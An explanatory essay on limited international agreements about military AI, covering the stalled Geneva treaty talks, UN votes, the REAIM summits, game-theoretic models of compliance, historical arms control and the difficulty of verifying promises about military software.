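# Limited international agreements on military AI: information sharing, cyber deterrence and use outside combat

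## Why broad rules have stalled and what a limited agreement is

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, or that somebody else runs for them. The term takes in machines with very little in common. A drone that picks out a vehicle and fires on it with no further orders from its crew is military AI. So is a program that sifts satellite images and hands an officer a ranked list of buildings to strike, and so is a program that predicts when a truck's gearbox will fail and books the repair. The drone can kill the wrong people by itself. The target list can lead an officer to kill them. The repair program will mostly just leave trucks in the wrong garage. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, also mentions counter-piracy, counter-terrorism and border security. (Official American documents now use a different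 word. On September 29, 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", a change that left the legal definition alone, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*)

Most diplomacy so far has sought rules for all military AI or for all autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. These proposals win large majorities at the United Nations but very little agreement from the states that build the systems. This has created interest in limited agreements, each of which covers one narrow practice without restricting military AI as a whole.

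### Five ways for states to hold back

Suppose two rival navies worry that their AI-piloted drones will fly too close to each other's warships and that a nervous captain will eventually shoot. They could deal with this in several ways.

The two governments could sign a treaty that keeps drones at least five kilometres away. Once each had ratified it under its own constitution, a government that flew a drone at four kilometres would be in breach of international law. Or the two leaders could announce the same limit in a joint statement. This would be a political commitment, which is a public promise with no legal force. A later government could drop it just by announcing the decision, and a government that broke it would face embarrassment and whatever the other side did in return.

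The navies could also agree only to tell each other a day ahead where their drones will fly. They would not have to give up any flights, but the captain would be less likely to mistake a survey for an attack. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, which is a step such as notification or an exchange of information that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

The remaining options need no agreement. One navy might adopt a unilateral policy, ordering its crews to keep their distance whatever the other does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, is a real example of a unilateral policy. Or both navies might practice tacit restraint, each staying away because it sees the other doing so, without discussing it. Tacit restraint takes almost no effort to set up, but it is fragile because neither side knows exactly where the other thinks the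 limit is.

Arms control here means agreed limits on developing, holding or using a weapon or military capability, and it can take more than one of these forms. In the example, the treaty and the joint statement are both arms control because they keep drones out of a zone, while the notification scheme is not. Legal force does not determine whether an agreement is arms control, since two states can limit a weapon by informal agreement or ratify a treaty that only requires them to send each other notices.

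### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which states have added protocols restricting particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any written agreement, and the rest of the phrase leaves open whether it will be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient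 basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view.

The experts had a draft, and many of the parties wanted to negotiate on it. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting when the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching such negotiations.

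The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. They argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. That law already obliges an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The argument has some merit, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is still answerable under that law. States that want new rules also affirmed in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that international law applies to these weapons.

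Supporters and opponents of a treaty disagree about whether existing law is adequate. That law mostly judges an attack by what a person knew and intended at the time, which is difficult when nobody looked at the particular target. Supporters want to ban some machines in advance. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and also any system whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. These prohibitions would add to existing law. Opponents may sincerely think the law is adequate, but they are also among the leading developers of such weapons, and the Associated Press reported from Geneva that Russia and the United States want a freer hand to build them.

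The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, firmly supports a treaty. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument in August 2026 in a joint appeal with the UN, reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Days later, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the critical elements of such an instrument. During the conference, it issued another appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

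European governments disagree about autonomous weapons. Austria is among the strongest supporters of a ban. On November 30, after the conference had closed, all parties in its parliament's foreign affairs committee backed one, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). Belgium and Ireland joined Austria in proposing negotiations. Support is weaker further east. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Ukraine was fighting Russia, and the others lie close to that war. The three Baltic states and Poland have since also left the 1997 treaty against landmines, citing the threat from Russia. A government that expects to face a larger army has an obvious motive to keep cheap automated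 weapons available.

The Geneva conference ran over into Saturday, November 21, and ended in a compromise. The parties gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to "elaborate" a possible accord, but left its legal force undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". "Elaborate" is arguably a small step up from the 2023 wording, since it points to drafting an accord rather than only its elements. But the consensus rule still applies in 2028, and nothing the parties agreed gives Washington or Moscow a new reason to drop its objection.

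The majority could go ahead alone, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s after the CCW had produced only weak limits. Their treaty now has around 160 parties, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might shame outsiders into some restraint, but it would not bind the states whose weapons worry the others most.

### Votes in the General Assembly

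In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, no country has a veto, and resolutions on autonomous weapons draw wide support. In October 2026, 163 states voted for one in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been near that level for years. The committee voted 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2025 result as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

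Some of the 163 states that voted in favor may not want a ban. In 2025 the committee called on the CCW to complete its draft elements with a view to future negotiations, and a government can vote for that while doubting that a treaty is wise. By the campaign's own count, 130 countries support a legally binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one. Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so they don't bind the states that oppose them, however large the majority. When the full Assembly voted in 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, while China, India and Israel abstained.

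The UN General Assembly took up military AI as a whole, beyond weapons, only in 2024. In resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), member states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, from design onwards. They also submitted their views, which the Secretary-General summarised in the UN report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025).

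A second resolution, 80/58, followed in 2025. The Netherlands introduced it with 63 co-sponsors, and its delegate tried to reassure the committee by saying, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to the United Nations transcript. The main new element was a meeting. According to UNODA, the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, followed by a written factual summary. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported a committee vote of 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025 by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. The United States and Russia voted no both times. Their opposition to even three days of informal talks suggests that a treaty on the same subject is a long way off.

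A companion resolution on AI and nuclear weapons also passed, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's review of 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that diplomatic efforts across the various forums grew in both breadth and depth that year. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent UN discussions as one more forum on military AI. The number of forums keeps rising, but the most heavily armed states have accepted no new limits in any of them.

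### Three summits, fewer signatures

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits were meant to set aside the question of legal force and collect political commitments from whoever was willing. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singapore research school, compares the three outcome documents. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a later count for the newest one.

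| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by mid-2026 | no | no |

Endorsements rose to a little over 60 and then fell at A Coruña, though less steeply than the first reports suggested. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day, but the number reached 40 by late February, and the Spanish ministry's list later reached 45. The loss of both superpowers matters more than the drop in the total. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are also missing from the Spanish list, although Ukraine and Romania are on it.

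The text was mild. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), another Reuters report, describes 20 non-binding principles. Signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and backed risk assessment, testing and training. They would share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", a phrase that lets each government decide how much to share. An expert commission attached to the summits had made five core recommendations, but by Harjani and Liu's reading the document included only two. States left out a binding agreement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

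Delegates and officials gave several explanations for why so many countries declined to sign such a modest document. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of signing anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those of the earlier summits. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while an adversary does not. The transatlantic tension may pass, but Afina's and Brekelmans's explanations are more discouraging for anyone drafting general principles, because they suggest that support shrinks as the principles start to require something.

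### What makes an agreement limited

An objection to any part of a rule covering all military AI can block the whole rule. A government happy to discuss repair software will refuse the package because it also covers drones, and one that cares about nuclear secrecy will refuse it because of a single paragraph. Negotiating the parts separately lets states agree on one that few of them object to, even though their objections to the others remain.

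An agreement is limited if its scope, the practice it covers, is narrow. Its parties, legal form and verification can vary. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its promise. In the naval example, the scope is drones near warships, the parties are two governments, and the form might be a joint statement. Verification is easy because each ship's own radar shows whether a drone came too close.

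Narrowing an agreement makes it easier to reach, but not easier to check. If the same two governments changed only the scope, and promised that an officer would review every target list a computer produces, their agreement would be just as narrow. But no radar could show one side whether an officer on the other side had read the list or clicked through it. Defection, which means breaking an agreement while the other side still keeps it, would be hard to notice.

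Limited agreements also face a political objection. Campaigners for a treaty complained after Geneva that states were putting off the real decision. They could say the same of limited agreements, because a government that has signed one can claim to have acted. The worry is reasonable, especially where rivals promise to give up only what neither of them wanted. But the Geneva talks have gone on for more than a decade without producing a rule, and a narrow agreement does not stop its parties from negotiating a wider one.

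The candidates differ a good deal in how much they would ask of rivals:

- Promises of human control require that a person, and not software alone, makes a specified military decision, as in the understanding that the United States and China reached in Shenzhen in 2026.
- Exchanges of information and data could cover testing and evaluation, the procedures by which a military finds out how a system performs and fails before and during use.
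- An incident channel, such as the one between the United States and China, is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a dangerous event involving AI.
- Deterrence of AI-enabled cyberattacks works by threatening to impose costs afterwards (punishment) or by making an attack unlikely to succeed (denial), and the threat of punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out the operation and with what confidence.
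- Agreed limits on cyber operations would put some targets off bounds, most plausibly critical infrastructure, the systems on which civilian life depends, such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications.
- Rules for use outside combat would govern military AI that plays no part in planning or carrying out an attack in an armed conflict, such as software for repairs, medicine or personnel work, an area that the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 already touches.

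## When rivals have reason to agree and to comply

Suppose two navies send uncrewed boats through the same strait, and two of the boats meet head-on. They pass safely if both turn right, but collide if one turns right and the other turns left. Neither government cares much which side the rule specifies, and once both have programmed their boats to turn right, neither gains anything by switching to left. In a coordination problem like this one, both sides gain from a shared rule, and the rule needs little enforcement.

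By contrast, a promise that an officer will review every target list a computer produces creates a temptation to cheat. Reviewing takes time, so an army that quietly drops the review can strike faster than an opponent that keeps it. Both governments may prefer that both armies review rather than neither, but each does best if it alone stops. Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) distinguished agreements that must overcome this temptation from those that only require coordination, and Snidal, in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), criticized scholars for treating temptation as the only obstacle to cooperation.

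The two kinds of problem need different agreements. For the boats, the two sides only need to publish the rule and make sure both understand it, but for the target lists, each side also needs a way to detect and punish cheating. Many agreements involve both problems. Two governments setting up an incident channel have to coordinate on a language and a telephone number, but each will later be tempted to cheat by keeping quiet about its own accidents.

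Coordination can also be hard when each side prefers its own version of the rule. Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can enforce an agreement more easily but also have more reason to haggle over its terms, because they will live with them for longer.

### How patience and detection keep a promise alive

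The Dutch defence minister blamed a "prisoner's dilemma" for the poor result at A Coruña. That is the standard model of temptation, and a version with numbers shows what it takes to overcome it. Each year, governments A and B choose whether to comply with an agreement or defect, and they score points:

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

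If they play only once, A should defect. Defecting gets A 5 points rather than 3 if B complies, and 1 rather than 0 if B defects. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3.

Repetition changes this, because B can punish next year what A does this year. How much A minds depends on its discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next year counts compared with this year. At d = 0.8, 3 points next year are worth 2.4 points today. Suppose each government complies until it notices the other defecting, and then never complies again. Suppose also that B takes k years to notice. A compares two totals:

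- Complying for good brings 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d).
- Defecting brings 5 points a year for k years and 1 point a year after that, which adds up to (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. So d must be at least 0.5 if B notices after one year, and at least 0.84 if B takes four years.

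If A has d = 0.8 and B would notice a defection within a year, complying is worth 15 points to A and defecting only 9, so A complies. If B would need four years to notice, defecting is worth 16.8 points, against still 15 for complying, so A defects. The quantity d^k is the weight A gives today to a point it will score after B has found out. With these payoffs, A complies if that weight is at least one half.

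The formula also shows why it helps to pick a practice that matters little in war. If the payoff from defecting alone were 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, and even with a four-year delay, d would only have to be at least 0.67.

The model leaves out mistakes. Real intelligence services raise false alarms, and a government that never forgives would then end an agreement that both sides were keeping. The threat of endless punishment is also hard to believe, because after a few bad years both sides would gain by restoring the agreement. The payoffs in the model never change, so it excludes the possibility that A uses years of undetected cheating to build something that makes B's punishment harmless. Even when the condition holds, compliance is possible but not assured, because permanent defection by both sides is also a stable outcome.

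Real governments also change hands, which alters their patience and payoffs but doesn't always hurt agreements. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty after unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible between enemies.

The model is crude, but it captures part of how states behave. No outside authority can force them to keep an arms control agreement, so they mostly rely on reciprocity, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) notes. It adds that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and one defection gives the others a reason to defect too. The best evidence on reciprocity comes from James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*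 (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports his finding that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying alone, but this was rare.

### When arms control has worked

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, went through attempts to control weapons from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They sort the conditions for success under two headings. Arms control is desirable when states dread a weapon more than they value it, whether because it is cruel, because it kills civilians or because it could set off an arms race. It is feasible when states can draw a clear line, stay behind it, see whether others do, and get by with few participants. Their history offers a success and a failure for each condition:

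| Condition | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is more horrible than useful | Battlefield gas in the Second World War | Worldwide nuclear disarmament |
| The line is clear | The 1995 ban on blinding lasers | The 1899 ban on gas, which covered only projectiles |
| States are able to comply | The 1899 ban on expanding bullets | Rules that made submarines surface and warn merchant ships |
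| States can check on each other | US–Soviet missile limits of 1972 | The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke in secret |
| Few states have to agree | Cold War treaties between the two superpowers | Limits on conventional forces in Europe, which collapsed when power was no longer split in two |

Some of these verdicts are matters of degree. Scharre and Lamberth count the biological weapons ban as a success overall because most states have complied with it, even though the Soviet Union was building a new weapons programme when it signed.

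Gas is the most instructive case because restraint failed in the First World War and largely held between the major powers in the Second. On April 22, 1915, German soldiers near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it. Germany claimed that it had broken no rule, since the gas had not come from projectiles. Within months the British were using chlorine too, and before long both sides were firing gas shells and had stopped pretending to comply. In the Second World War, the major powers each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it on one another. Scharre and Lamberth don't think the new treaty that had come into force between the wars was decisive. By 1939 armies had learned that gas caused great suffering without changing the result of battles, and that the enemy would respond in kind. Japan did use some gas against China, which had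 none to retaliate with.

Restraint over bombing cities failed because of an accident. Germany and Britain both held back at first, but in August 1940 German bombers flew off course at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler replied with the Blitz. An agreement is fragile if one navigation error can end it, and software can make such errors too.

Legal force made little or no difference in these cases. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement to stop exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons, has mostly worked since 1985. This suggests that political commitments can work without being legally binding.

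Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans have generally done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others, because exceptions grow in wartime. Yet a complete ban on military AI is hopeless, and they compare it to states in the late 19th century agreeing on "no industrialization". A limited agreement can avoid the problem by covering a narrow subject and allowing no exceptions within it. "Software alone will never launch a nuclear weapon" is such a rule, unlike "We will use AI targeting only where appropriate".

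I would not lean too hard on any single row of the table.

Scharre and Lamberth judged the cases themselves, in hindsight, and it is easier to call a weapon useless once armies have stopped using it. They also acknowledge that many of the successes involve weapons that were never very effective, so the agreements may be only part of the reason for those successes.

### The danger of letting inspectors in

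Inspections can be dangerous for the state that admits them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, though rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and they ask why states refuse.

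In their model, state A monitors and state B might arm. In each round A either takes some costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit A's monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm in secret. If B keeps the monitors out, A has only its own spies and satellites, and a deal can hold only if

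d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c

Here d is again the discount factor, p is the chance that one round of secret arming produces the weapon, and q is the chance that A catches an attempt that has not yet produced it. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and c is the cost of arming. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. A needs a higher q if B could build the weapon quickly or if the weapon would change the balance of power.

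If A's own intelligence can't give it a good enough chance of catching violations, B has to admit inspectors. But an inspector looking for banned missiles may also see where B's air defences are, which would improve A's prospects in a war. Suppose A needs a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. If inspections become dangerous for B only above 80 percent, the two can agree on a level between 60 and 80. If they become dangerous at 40 percent, no level of inspection is acceptable to both, even if both governments sincerely want a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

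They tested the argument on three rivalries, using government records and earlier histories. In one of them, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both his personal security and hiding the weapons programmes. Saddam had good reason to fear for his safety, because the United States was trying to get him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

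Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so ordinary espionage was enough to check compliance. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so a deal on air forces would have needed inspections, and Britain did not want anyone to discover how low its stocks had run. The United States and the Soviet Union later faced the same difficulty over intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections, helped by a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

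The Iraq case is persuasive because captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing the risk. It is harder to judge how widely the theory applies. The three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how often fear of inspection prevented a deal. The problem is probably worse for smaller powers. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects monitoring and security to be harder to combine where forces are small, as in South Asia, presumably because a few inspections could expose much of what a country has.

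### When military and civilian technology look alike

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe then asked, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), why some technologies need much more inspection than others. They listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and divided them into 29 episodes because a few changed character over time. They rated each episode on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe then examined whether states had reached agreements and what had stood in the way.

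| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970: agreements met few obstacles | 16 episodes, including warships and tanks: many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology: some agreements, at times with intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

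Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only arms control treaty in it is the ban on biological weapons, and they regard that treaty's verification problems as a serious flaw.

Space technology is their best evidence because it moved from one category to another while the rivals stayed the same. In 1967, when satellites were few and simple, the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments signed missile treaties in the same years, so bad relations alone can't explain the failure.

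Explanations differ for why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but limits succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets, because military missiles had moved into hardened silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. As evidence, they cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed these physical differences. The two explanations are compatible, but the first suggests building better sensors, while the second suggests making military systems look different from civilian ones.

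Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems differ in their code and because armies will use AI for almost everything. This prediction extrapolates from a handful of dead-zone cases, and their list excludes technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI. Still, the reasoning is plausible, and it leads them to suggest limiting how states use such technologies rather than whether they own them. An observer can see a drone fly too close to a warship without reading its software. But the victim may learn of a violation only after the damage has happened.

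### Whether limited agreements do more harm than good

The case for limited agreements is that negotiators can choose a subject where cheating brings little advantage, outsiders can observe the behaviour, and two governments are enough to make a difference. Lamberth and Scharre recommend starting with such "low-hanging fruit" to build habits of cooperation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures as a tool that worked well in the Cold War.

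The case against them runs roughly as follows:

1. A limited agreement makes a government feel safer than it is.
2. Its terms favour whichever side is ahead.
3. It drains support for a binding treaty.
4. Therefore no agreement would be better than a limited one.

Few people would accept every premise on the list, because those who worry about false security tend to distrust all treaties, while those who worry about reducing support strongly want one. Each premise still deserves an answer.

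**False security.** NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that the US government protects the arms control process for its own sake, is slow to call out cheating, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the repeated game, a slow response has the same effect as slow detection. If a violation is detected after one year and the government says nothing for three more, the delay k is 4, and a rival needs a discount factor of at least 0.84 to keep complying. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s, shows how long a state can cheat on a ban that other states cannot verify.

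The premise is much weaker for agreements that don't require anyone to give something up. A navy that receives notice of drone flights still has its radar and guns, so it loses little if the notices are false. The premise is strongest for promises such as human review of target lists, where an army might slow itself down for years because it believed a rival's promise.

There is some truth in the claim that agreements favour the leader. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three aims governments bring to negotiations, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Scharre and Lamberth describe several export-control arrangements as "security cartels", in which states that have a weapon agree to keep it from others.

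However, a state that is behind can usually refuse. Vaynman and Volpe think China is unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. So a lopsided proposal will often produce no agreement, which is disappointing but not the harm that the premise implies. Lopsided agreements can also be useful. The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, and today there are nine. Some scholars believe the superpowers coerced some countries into joining.

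Limited agreements need not drain support for broader treaties, since several broader treaties have followed limited ones. The 1925 ban covered only the use of chemical and biological weapons, but states extended it to possession of biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. By 2022, they had destroyed 99 percent of their declared chemical stockpiles. Landmines are closer to the present dispute. Campaigners won a full ban in 1997 despite the CCW's weak limits of 1980, and that success probably helped them win the ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

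Other small agreements did not lead to broader ones. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s held down spending on large warships for over a decade, but never spread to aircraft or armies. The space treaty of 1967 was not followed by one on anti-satellite weapons. In both cases governments tried to go further and failed because of problems with verification, not because they had lost interest. These histories can't prove that the early agreements caused the later ones, because a period of good relations could have produced both. But they are evidence against the idea that a modest agreement usually prevents an ambitious one.

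A series of agreements can also shrink. American and Soviet negotiators built one missile treaty on another from 1972 onwards, but the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles have since collapsed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

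## How promises about military software can be checked

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the same munition can switch between a mode in which an officer must approve the dive and one in which the drone's computer decides alone. An inspector would see the same wings, camera and warhead in either mode. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that lethal autonomy "might be just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon.

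An army could load a different version of its software an hour after inspectors had read the code, which, as Lamberth and Scharre note, is far quicker than building another missile. Deleting a program in front of witnesses also proves little, unlike sawing up the last banned bomber, because a copy may be stored elsewhere. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself.

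Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used a neutron detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's harmful tendencies that experts would all accept.

### What exactly a government promises

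How much this matters depends on whether a government's promise is about what its machines can do, how it uses them, how its staff make decisions, or what it will tell the other side.

| Subject of the promise | Example | Evidence that the government kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Our drones cannot choose targets by themselves | The drones lack the hardware to run such software |
| Use | Our drones stay five kilometres from your warships | The warships' radar tracks |
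| Process | An officer reviews every target list | Records of each review that nobody could alter unseen |
| Communication | We announce drone flights a day ahead | Notices that arrive on time and match the flights |

Promises about how military AI is used are easy to check only if the use is visible. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of AI in nuclear command, which an adversary probably could not observe.

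Whether a promise can be checked also depends on its wording. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI system unless it specifies the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. Zhao writes about companies, but the argument also applies to armies. The promise "A person approves every attack" fails this test. A better version would cover every drone strike between January and June, require a named officer to approve each target before the strike, and specify which logs count as proof.

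Even then, the claim is easier to contradict than to support. One proven strike without approval contradicts it. To support it, a checker must know that the logs captured every strike and that every strike had approval. If a necessary log is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, which is awkward for a government that has to decide whether to keep its own side of the agreement.

### Watching from outside

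The easiest method is to watch how the other side's weapons behave. Kallenborn lists several clues. A drone that reacts much faster than a person could is probably operating autonomously. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events probably don't each have a pilot. If a wrecked drone has no means of receiving commands, it almost certainly operated autonomously, while one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have. Finding such a chip proves little, since it may only help a human-approved drone steer.

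An army can obscure this evidence by fitting its drones with self-destruct charges and encrypting their memory, and a large formation may only be following GPS routes programmed beforehand. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that the drone had worked that way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could. Neither account establishes whether a person chose the targets.

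Observing a side in combat reveals no secrets beyond those it exposes by fighting, although publishing the evidence may reveal how good the observer's sensors are. Investigators already trace drone parts to their makers, but using wreckage to establish who made the decision was still a research proposal in 2025.

States can also watch for testing. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argued that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials in fully autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. This is plausible in peacetime, but a country at war could hide its trials at the front among thousands of ordinary drones.

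### Inspections and limits on visible features

Inspectors on a base can count weapons, examine hardware and, if the owner lets them, read the software installed that day. To deal with later updates, Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that alert inspectors whenever the code changes, or chips with the permitted code built in permanently. The alerts could backfire, because an army that fixed an innocent bug just before a war would also set one off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure hardware that could let a state prove that its drones require a human in the loop, but such hardware still needs years of development.

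Software inspection also involves an acute trade-off between transparency and security, because code that shows how a weapon recognises targets also shows how to fool it. Altmann expects armed forces to refuse such inspections.

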